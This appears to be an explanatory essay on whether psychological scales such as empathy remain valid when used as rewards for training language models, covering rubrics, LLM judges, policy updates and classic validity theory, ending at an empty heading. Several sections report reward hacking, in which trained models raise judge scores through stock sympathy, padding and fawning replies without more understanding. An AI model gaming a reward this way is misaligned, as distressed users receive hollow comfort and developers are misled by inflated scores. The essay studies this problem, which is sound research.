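# Construct validity of psychological concepts used as rewards for language models

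## How a psychological concept becomes a training reward

Psychologists and linguists have built many scales for qualities such as empathy, politeness and warmth. These qualities are constructs, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. A construct's operationalisation is the procedure that gives it a value, including the questions, the labels and the scoring rule. Researchers designed many of these procedures to describe how people talk to one another. In the 2020s, developers of language models, the programs that generate the text of chatbots, began using them in training. They score each reply a model writes and adjust the model so that later replies score higher, which makes the score a reward. Whether a score used this way still measures empathy is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a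 score as a measure of the construct for a stated use.

In an invented case, a woman writes late at night: "The care home rang about Dad again and I let it ring out. Two years I've picked up every time. What kind of daughter does that?" A sympathetic reply might be: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. That sounds incredibly hard. Your feelings are completely valid, and you are not alone." A more specific reply might be: "You missed one call in two years of picking up. Were you dreading what they'd say, or just worn out? If it might be urgent, the night desk can tell you in a minute." Unlike the specific reply, which fits only her message, the sympathetic one would fit almost any unhappy message.

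Phrases such as "that sounds incredibly hard" are markers, which are observable features of text that raters or models treat as signs of a construct. The substance is what the markers ought to indicate. For empathy, it could be at least four things: what the replier feels for the woman, how well the replier understands her situation, how the reply affects her as she reads it, and how she fares afterwards. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. The specific reply shows more understanding, but she may find it brusque and take more comfort from the sympathetic one, and neither text shows whether she will sleep that night. A claim that a score measures empathy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these is meant.

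### From a theory to a number

In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a single system that covers nearly every step from a psychological theory to a trained model. They began with the Empathy Cycle, a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard set out in 1981. In it, one person takes in another's experience until it becomes vivid (resonation) and conveys that understanding (expression). The other person attends to the response and comes to feel understood (reception).

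The cycle is an exchange between two people, but Wang and colleagues train on single messages, which leaves out the woman's chance to say that a reply missed the point. Resonation changes even more, from an experience in the theory to a short written analysis of the user's state. Their model writes this analysis before it replies, and the system scores it.

A taxonomy then determines which behaviours count, and taxonomies differ. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a taxonomy for online peer support that gives a zero to a reply offering only advice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes "proactive empathy", which means strengthening the user's ability to move forward once the reply has shown understanding.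 The sentence about the night desk could earn credit as proactive empathy but would earn none under EPITOME.

Rating instructions define levels for each category. Wang and colleagues anticipated the problem of stock validation. Their five-point scale for expression gives a 2 to a polite reply built from it, and the sympathetic reply would presumably get the same score. But a 5 for expression requires evocative, almost literary phrasing, which is different from empathy. A 5 for reception requires a user who feels grateful and eager to go on talking, and it is far from obvious that the woman is better off for wanting to talk to a chatbot past midnight.

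Raters then apply the instructions. Sharma and colleagues recruited eight crowdworkers and trained them by phone and on practice posts before they labelled about 10,000 exchanges. Raters like these read other people's conversations, so the labels do not include the recipient's own judgment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives, and that asking distressed people for ratings carries ethical risks.

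Such labels can train a classifier, a model that predicts the label for new text. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained sometimes mislabeled phrases such as "You are not alone" as strong signs of understanding, and the sympathetic reply ends with that phrase. The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score text against written criteria. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and use no human labels during training. For reception, their prompt tells the judge to imagine being the user, so a model's estimate replaces the woman's own perception.

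It is uncertain how accurate such guesses are. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) reports that LLM judges predicted average empathy better than its separate dimensions, which suggests that they can assess empathy in general but not in detail. *Echo-N1* (2025) finds general-purpose models unreliable as judges of empathy even with strong prompting. Simple mistakes in the judge's prompt can also make a score invalid. In the appendix to *PERM*, the prompt for expression asks the judge to score the analysis, although the paper's equations apply that score to the reply. This may be only an error in the printed text, but a judge given the wrong passage would still return an integer from 1 to 5, so the score would not reveal the mistake.

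Finally, Wang and colleagues combine the three scores into one number. They rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean, so a low score on any dimension lowers the result sharply. An exchange that earns 0.8 for expression, 0.8 for reception and 0.2 for resonation gets 3 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 0.4, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. An exchange with 0.4 on all three also gets 0.4, so later steps can't distinguish the first exchange, which is warm but mistaken, from the second, which is mediocre throughout. The system then subtracts up to half a point for poor general quality, such as padding or flattery. *Empathy-R1* (2025) discards still more information by cutting a trained model's empathy score at a threshold, so that every reply above it earns the same reward.

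### Preference models and rubrics

Developers obtain rewards for open-ended text mainly in two ways, by learning them from human choices or by writing criteria down.

Learning from choices needs a reward model, a model trained to give replies a score that serves as the training signal. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Annotators see two replies to the same message and pick one. The reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, then learns scores that make those choices likely, on the assumption that

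$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Only differences matter, so the score has no natural zero. More important here, the data record which reply won and leave out why. If annotators often prefer replies like the sympathetic one, a reward model can fit their choices by detecting apologies just as well as by detecting understanding.

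An LLM judge scores a model's responses against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this has become a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to calculate the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The weights of the desirable criteria that were met and the undesirable criteria that were avoided are added together, then divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

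A rubric for the woman's message might have four criteria: expresses sympathy (weight 3), tells her she is not alone (2), refers to something particular in her message (3), and lectures her (undesirable, 2). The sympathetic reply meets the first two and earns the points for not lecturing, so it scores 7 out of 10. The specific reply scores 5 because it doesn't express sympathy outright or tell her she is not alone. If the sympathetic reply added "after two years", it would score 10, even though there would be no more understanding behind it than before.

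### The policy update

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. When the system is a language model, each action is a complete reply to a message. The model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing replies. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy writes several replies to the same message (six in the experiments of Huang and colleagues). The algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average and changes the model's parameters to make replies with above-average rewards more likely.

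Lambert explains that the reward usually applies to the whole reply, and this is the last step at which information is lost. If a rewarded reply opens with stock sympathy and goes on to a real insight, the update makes both more likely.

Left alone, this process can carry a model far from ordinary prose. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, and the full objective becomes

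$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a message, $y$ a reply, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over replies the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that the starting model would rarely have generated. A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model but limits how far training can raise the reward.

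The KL penalty does little to prevent empty sympathy, because it discourages text that the starting model is unlikely to write, and stock sympathy is likely. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model writes sympathetic replies fifty times as often as specific ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the rubric scores above, 0.7 for sympathetic replies and 0.5 for specific ones, the ratio rises from 50 to about 370. Even if a better rubric swapped the two scores, sympathetic replies would still be about seven times as common.

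### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but fails to improve, or even harms, what developers meant the reward to track. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the term only when the true objective gets worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term for things like length and flattery, and random noise. In this model, hacking occurs when training increases the bias term. The formula assumes that true quality is one definite thing. For empathy, it would have to be feeling, understanding, effect or welfare, and papers on empathy rewards do not always specify which.

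The clearest measurements come from medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rubrics in both fields and had a panel of three stronger models grade its answers again. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

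Better judging did not fix the flaws in the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward including some statement, which a model can meet by adding sentences.

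Wang and colleagues used the same small model and the same weak judge for empathy, so the medical result is relevant to theirs, though nobody has shown that the error rates would be similar. They did see a similar problem when they weakened or removed the penalty for poor general quality, as the model's replies became fawning. Without the penalty, its warmth score on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence test scored by an LLM judge, rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, while depth of insight fell from 13.8 to 13.4. These shifts are small and reported without error bars, but they are what one would expect if markers of empathy were increasing at the expense of understanding.

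Human readers' judgements are somewhat more favourable. In a study with 68 participants, readers found the fully trained *PERM* model more empathic than the untrained one in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday dialogues. Against a model trained on a general-purpose reward with no psychology in it, *PERM* won 50.0% of comparisons on everyday dialogues and 66.7% on the harder scenarios of EQ-Bench3. Huang and colleagues asked fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds to choose among three empathy-trained models, and the annotators chose the team's own model 51.5% of the time. Training on a psychological rubric can evidently produce replies that readers like, but these readers were onlookers, and their preferences don't show how the replies would affect someone in distress.

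### Three uses of a score

Researchers can use the same score to describe human conversation, evaluate a finished model or train one. To describe conversation, Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, and found that supporters did not become more empathic with experience. Those supporters were writing to strangers in trouble and saw no scores. If the classifier overrates "You are not alone", it adds some error to the study but gives nobody a reason to write the phrase more often.

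Evaluation applies the score to text written by a model instead of a person. A model can reproduce sympathetic phrases from its training data whether or not it has tracked the situation, so a marker that was informative among volunteers may be less informative for models. Scores on different benchmarks can also conflict. *Kardia-R1* (2025) trained a model on rubric scores for qualities such as emotional grounding. When Huang and colleagues tested it with one of their judges, it scored higher than its starting model on a benchmark with simulated users (25.5 against 9.1) but lower on EQ-Bench3 (28.8 against 42.5). Both benchmarks test skills that their makers associate with empathy.

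In training, the classifier's score changes the model that writes the replies. If the classifier overrates "You are not alone", sampled replies that contain the phrase score above the group average, the update makes the phrase more likely, and the next round of sampling starts from the updated model. An error that would stay fixed in a descriptive study therefore pushes the model further toward the phrase over repeated updates.

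Much of the evidence for these scales comes from using them to describe text rather than to train models. In written exchanges between people, Sharma and colleagues found that their raters largely agreed, and that people in distress were 79% more likely to follow a supporter after an empathic exchange than after one that scored zero. The central question is whether this evidence carries over to training, where the model writes as it does because the score rewarded it.

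## What construct validity means and how it is tested

The finding that people in distress tended to follow empathic supporters is evidence for the scale that Sharma and colleagues used. How strong that evidence is depends on what validity means, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s. In that decade, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" for the research behind tests that have no agreed standard to check them against. An employer can compare a hiring test with later job performance, but no equivalent standard exists for empathy or anxiety.

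### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl, two of the committee's members, worked out the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.) The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and others are possible. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more over a failure. In the example, the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career goals, a pattern that anxiety would produce but ambition would not.

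A theory of anxiety determines which of these correlations should be high and which should be close to zero. Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of interlocking laws a nomological network. The laws may connect constructs to each other, constructs to observables, or observables to each other. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. If none of the laws involved anything observable, no result could count against the test, so Cronbach and Meehl do not accept such a construct as scientific.

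Suppose that empathy means understanding another person's situation. A small network might then include the predictions that supporters who understand will write things that fit only the message in front of them, that recipients of such replies feel understood, and that people who feel understood disclose more. Another prediction might be that understanding has little to do with the length of a reply. The finding about following supporters concerns only one part of this network, and flattery could also explain it, since people may follow someone who flatters them. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours, because a rival explanation is unlikely to account for all of them.

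The people who use a test must also accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works. The same problem arises with the two taxonomies that classify the sentence on the night desk differently. A study showing that practical suggestions raise an empathy score would support a scale that includes proactive empathy and count against one built on EPITOME.

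Besides correlations, researchers can test construct validity by comparing groups that ought to differ, observing how people arrive at their answers, or finding out what changes a score. One thing that can change a score is coaching, and training a model on a score is an extreme form of it. If coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, it has little.

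Analyzing how a test is scored is sometimes enough to show that it doesn't measure what it is meant to. Many early studies defined empathy as how accurately a judge could predict a person's answers to a questionnaire after observing them briefly. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on how the judge tended to predict anyone's answers. A judge who expects ordinary answers from most people will often be right without having noticed anything about the person being judged. The sympathetic reply to the woman scores well for the same reason.

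Cronbach and Meehl doubt that a single coefficient can usually express construct validity, but they show how to set upper and lower limits on it. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variance they have in common. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The construct therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variance. By the same reasoning, if an empathy score correlated 0.5 with reply length, a quarter of its variance would come from something outside the small network above.

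When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers who respond by changing the scoring must validate the new version on fresh data. By that standard, if a developer gives an LLM judge a scale written for trained raters and adds a new rule for combining the scores, the result is a new test that needs its own validation.

### Several traits, several methods

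Two measures can correlate just because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the score. They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table. The table gives convergent evidence if different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence if measures of different traits correlate less strongly.

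The numbers in the table below are invented. An LLM judge and the recipients score the same replies for politeness and for empathy, which here means the understanding a reply shows. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations expected if the same method measured the same trait again.

| | Judge: empathy | Judge: politeness | Recipients: empathy | Recipients: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
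| Judge: empathy | (0.89) | | | |
| Judge: politeness | 0.69 | (0.89) | | |
| Recipients: empathy | 0.35 | 0.07 | (0.65) | |
| Recipients: politeness | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.26 | (0.65) |

Campbell and Fiske check such a table in four ways. Correlations between two methods' measures of the same trait, here 0.35, should be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here 0.07. The invented data pass both checks. The 0.35 should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. It is above the recipients' correlation (0.26) but far below the judge's (0.69). Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so this check would need a third trait, such as warmth.

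A researcher who had only the judge's scores would see the 0.69 and might report that polite replies tend to be empathic. Yet the table comes from a model in which they barely do. Let $E$ and $P$ be a reply's actual empathy and politeness, with a correlation of 0.2. Let $M$ be the judge's general impression of the reply, such as how polished it sounds, which is unrelated to either. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the judge's two scores are

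$$J_E = 0.5E + 0.8M + e_1, \qquad J_P = 0.5P + 0.8M + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent random errors. The correlation between the scores is then

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.8 \;=\; 0.05 + 0.64 \;=\; 0.69$$

The traits contribute 0.05 and the shared impression 0.64. In the recipients' scores, the trait has a weight of 0.7 and their own general impression has a weight of 0.4, which produces the remaining figures.

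A second LLM judge might not expose the problem. If it had the same weights and formed the same impression, its empathy scores would correlate 0.89 with the first judge's, but empathy would contribute only 0.25 of that 0.89. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two judges built on similar models is closer to reliability, and the same is probably true of agreement between a judge and a recipient simulated by a similar model.

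Real data can look much like the invented table. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The word test had a reliability of 0.28, so random error explains part of the low correlation, but correcting for that error would raise it only to about 0.27. A test of social intelligence gave no evidence of a separate social ability. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.31 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness that used similar tasks.

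Discriminant evidence is never complete. A researcher can show that an empathy score differs from measures of politeness and flattery, but the score may still coincide with a trait nobody thought to test. When two methods of measuring the same trait don't converge, one or both may be poor, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last possibility is serious for empathy, because a response can be empathetic in one sense of the word but not in another.

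The multitrait-multimethod table still appeals to researchers after more than sixty years, but the statistical models that psychologists later built on it often fail to produce stable estimates. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes using a measurement model to remove random error from the correlations, then returning to Campbell and Fiske's original checks.

### Interpretation, use and consequences

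Psychologists long treated content, predictive and construct validity as separate kinds, any one of which could be enough. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined them into a single concept. He defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. A test is therefore valid or invalid only under a particular interpretation. For example, the same empathy score may be valid for describing conversations but not for training a language model.

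Messick names two main threats to construct validity. Construct under-representation means that a measure leaves out important parts of the construct. An empathy scale that counted only expressions of sympathy would miss the understanding in the specific reply to the woman. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons outside the construct. If a judge gives longer replies higher marks for empathy, padding a reply raises its score. Irrelevant variance can also lower scores, as when a judge marks down an understanding reply for clumsy English. Both threats can affect the same score.

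The definition of the construct determines which differences are irrelevant. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, a soothing tone is relevant to empathy only if empathy means the effect on the woman as she reads, rather than understanding.

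Messick sorts the evidence for validity into six aspects. Content evidence is about whether the tasks and categories cover the construct, and substantive evidence is about whether the mental processes the theory describes take place. Structural evidence concerns the rule that combines parts into a score. Generalisability is about whether results hold for other people, tasks and raters. External evidence includes Campbell and Fiske's table, and consequential evidence concerns the effects of using the scores.

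The structural aspect is easy to overlook, but it matters for rewards. Under the rubric for the woman's message, sympathy could make up for inattention, whereas the harmonic mean in *PERM* limits this. A developer who picks a formula is therefore making an assumption about empathy, namely whether strength in one part of it can make up for weakness in another.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as an argument. Whoever uses a score sets out the steps from the number to the decision, with the assumptions behind each, and then looks for evidence where the argument most needs it. Messick recounts Kane's example from 1992, a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or to calculus, for which Kane examined seven assumptions. An argument for an empathy reward might run as follows:

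1. The judge applied the rubric correctly to this reply.
2. It would do so for other messages and with other wordings of its prompt.
3. Replies that score well show an understanding of the person who wrote.
4. Users will be better off if the model writes more such replies.

Evidence for the first step does not support the fourth. Messick thinks this approach helps researchers set priorities, but he warns that an argument may omit an assumption. Kane listed seven assumptions, for example, but not that good marks in some algebra skills can offset bad marks in others.

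The consequential aspect has been the most controversial. Messick counts a bad outcome against a test's validity only when it comes from under-representation of the construct or irrelevant variance. Suppose the woman talks to a chatbot until morning and never rings the care home. If the reward had favoured soothing phrases over understanding, her case would point to a flaw in the measure. If the replies did show understanding, and feeling understood kept her from ringing, the measure may be sound and the mistake was to train on it.

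### Whether validity is a judgement or a fact

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) reduces validity to two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. The definition does not mention correlations with other attributes. On this view, researchers should instead study how the attribute affects the score.

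In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate what validity means from how anyone can know that a test is valid, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. Messick's definition combines them. If validity is a fact about causes, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, or invalid despite a great deal of evidence. *Causal Rasch models* sides with Borsboom, quoting his reply to Messick that validity is "the property being judged" rather than a judgement. It concludes that the consequences of using a measure, however important, have nothing to do with its validity.

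Borsboom and his co-authors also object to the nomological network. According to *Primacy of theory?*, they argue that the older account lets a test count as valid when the relations among scores match the relations in a theory, even if the attribute does not exist. In the invented table, someone whose theory linked politeness closely to empathy would mistake the judge's 0.69 for confirmation, although most of it came from a shared impression.

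A defender of Messick can answer that nobody can observe the attribute directly. Anyone who claims that empathy caused a score will need much the same evidence that Messick lists, and the causal definition does not specify how much is enough. Messick also argues that interpreting a score already involves values, starting with the name of the construct. Calling a scale "empathy" suggests that a higher score is better. Even if validity excludes these value judgments, somebody still has to examine them before a developer trains a model on the scale.

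An empathy reward can be valid on one account and not on the other. The effect of a reply on the woman comes after the reply, so it cannot cause a judge's score of the text. On the causal account, the judge can therefore only predict that effect, however accurately, whereas her own rating can measure it because her reaction causes the rating. On Messick's account, the judge's scores would have good support as a measure of the effect if they tracked recipients' reactions across many topics and kinds of user. The judge could still be valid on the causal account if it were said to measure the text's power to comfort, which the text has before anyone reads it. But someone would then have to show that this power, and not some other feature of the wording, causes the score.

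Feeling is harder still, since the causal account would require the model to feel something. Understanding is more promising, because a developer can change a fact in the woman's message, such as from one missed call in two years to one every week, and check whether the reply changes accordingly and whether the score drops if the reply doesn't change.

For a reward, it is better to ask first whether the construct causes the score, because a model can learn to produce anything else that raises the score. Whether the score suits its intended use also matters, since an accurate measure of understanding might still be a bad thing to maximise.

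Scales for people often fall short on either account of validity. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Borsboom (2006) found that psychologists still relied on routines much like those of the 1950s, such as computing internal consistency and looking over tables of correlations. Developers who adopt a published scale may have little evidence that it is valid.

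### Reflective and formative constructs

The causal account fits some constructs better than others. A reflective construct causes its indicators, as a fever raises the readings of several thermometers. The indicators of a formative construct make it up. Socioeconomic status, for instance, is often a composite of income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status on such an index, but the index does not cause the pay rise. In symbols, with $\eta$ for the construct, $x_i$ for the indicators and $\varepsilon_i$ for error,

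$$\text{reflective: } x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \text{formative: } \eta = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Whether a construct is reflective or formative changes what counts as evidence of its validity. Indicators of a reflective construct should correlate, and a researcher can often swap one for another. Indicators of a formative construct may be unrelated, and removing one changes the construct. Consistent with this, Cronbach and Meehl warn that high correlations among a test's items support its validity only if the theory calls for them.

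A rubric's weighted total is formative in its arithmetic, since the criterion scores make it up. But the name "empathy" suggests a reflective construct, a single quality in the replier that produces both the sympathy and the attention to detail. If empathy is reflective, adding "after two years" to the sympathetic reply raises the score without changing the replier's empathy. If empathy is defined as the weighted total, the same addition makes the reply more empathic by definition, and the remaining question is why anyone should want that total. Borsboom's conditions would then apply to each criterion separately, since a total does not cause its own parts. *PERM* fits neither model neatly, because its three scores stand for successive stages of one exchange.

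Even a reflective construct may not carry over from a group to an individual. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, defend the view that the unobserved variables in test models are real causes, but add that a model of differences between people does not establish a cause at work within any one person. For example, supporters who understand more may write more specific replies than others do, but one supporter's replies may not grow more specific as her understanding grows. Training changes a single writer, the model, so evidence from differences among human writers doesn't establish that the construct causes changes in the model's replies.

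### Carrying the standards over to language models

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a framework, dating from 2025, for assessing validity in studies that use language models. It combines psychometrics, which is concerned with what scores mean, and causal inference, which is concerned with whether a study supports a conclusion about cause and effect. Lin calls this dual validity. Stronger claims require more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to label texts may need to show only that the labels are accurate and that results stay stable when the prompt changes. A researcher who attributes a psychological trait to the model needs evidence of construct validity from the start, and one who uses the model to explain human thought needs still more evidence.

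An empathy reward involves both kinds of claim. The judge is a tool, and its agreement with trained raters partly supports its use. But its accuracy on human text does not establish that the trained model is more empathic, which is a claim about the model itself. Lin gives reasons for caution about such claims. In one study, relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Models have also agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin recommends computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming the human mechanism. An analog of empathy might require a model to keep track of a user's situation and adapt its replies, without any claim that the model has feelings.

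Model size complicates discriminant evidence, a difficulty that human testing does not have. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models. Psychologists use factor models to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. When Kearns fitted one to the leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Computer scientists' scaling methods, which build on the regular improvement of models with size, ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with error. It fitted the data better than the factor model and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling approach. An empathy benchmark that ranked models by size would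 raise the same suspicion as the social intelligence test, that it actually measures general ability.

A model's agreement with human raters can also mislead. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) calls an LLM "theory-naive" when it labels text without testing the relations that define the construct. In a study Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated between 0.21 and 0.35 with the raters', but both sets of scores correlated only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters treated negations as signs of rejection, although negations weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. People and models can evidently share a method, so comparing their scores does not guarantee the independence that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

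Pita's remedy, grain calibration, splits a construct into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory. The LLM answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer. An explicit rule, such as a logistic regression fitted to human labels, then combines the answers. If a question that the theory treats as essential gets almost no weight, the researcher revises the questions and fits the rule again. For the replies to the woman, one question might ask whether the reply mentions something particular in her message, and another whether it recognises what the missed call means to her. If the rule gave all the weight to the first question, a reply could pass just by including "after two years", and the researcher could see this problem from the weights.

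This is a proposal without original data, and the rule still learns from human labels, so it can inherit a mistake that the labellers share. Pita stops splitting questions once each is simple enough for an LLM to answer from surface features of the text. That should make the labels more dependable, but if the rule were used in training, a model could learn to produce those features one question at a time.

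## What agreement between raters does and does not show

The raters in the speed-dating study partly agreed with one another but predicted the outcome poorly. Researchers still often offer agreement as the first evidence for a scale, because it requires only a second rater and no theory of the construct. Agreement measures inter-rater reliability, which is how far independent raters give the same scores beyond what chance would produce.

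### Agreement beyond chance

The share of identical scores can be misleading. If nine in ten replies show no understanding, two raters who hand out scores at random in those proportions will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's weighted kappa corrects for this. In its most common form, it compares how far apart two raters are on the same reply with how far apart they would be if someone shuffled their scores:

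$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference on the same reply}}{\text{mean squared difference between randomly paired scores}}$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. The statistic weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

Suppose two raters score ten replies for understanding, from 0 (none) to 2 (strong):

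| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Raters A and B differ by one point on three of the ten replies, so the mean squared difference is 0.3. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives 100 pairs with a mean squared difference of 1.1. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3/1.1 = 0.73.

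Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but works for any number of raters. It estimates chance disagreement by pooling all the scores and comparing each one with every other. Here the pool has 20 scores with a mean squared difference of 1.15, so alpha is 0.74. Alpha falls sharply when one rater is consistently stricter. If A gave every reply a 4 and B gave every reply a 2, they would always differ by two points, but about half the pairs drawn from the pool would match, so alpha would be close to −1.

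Some studies instead report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from consistent differences between the things rated. It depends on the material as well as the raters. If the quality of the replies has a variance of 1 and each rater's errors add another 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters score replies from one competent model, whose quality has a variance of only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.2 even though their errors are no larger. Kappa and alpha also depend on the material, so a figure from one study may not apply to another.

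### What unreliability does to a correlation

Random error in ratings makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of two measures with independent errors, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between how much understanding a reply shows and how understood its recipient feels is 0.6. If one rater scores the replies with a reliability of 0.5 and the recipients report their feelings with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.38. If both reliabilities were 0.5, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.5.

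Averaging the ratings of $k$ similar raters raises reliability from $\rho$ to $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. If three raters each have a reliability of 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.75, and the correlation in the example rises to 0.46. Kappa and alpha are only rough substitutes for $\rho$ in these formulas, because they fall when one rater is stricter than another, but a difference in strictness does not weaken a correlation.

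Under the attenuation formula, an LLM judge that measured understanding perfectly would correlate only 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single human rater whose reliability was 0.5. A developer who saw only that correlation might attribute the rater's errors to the judge.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

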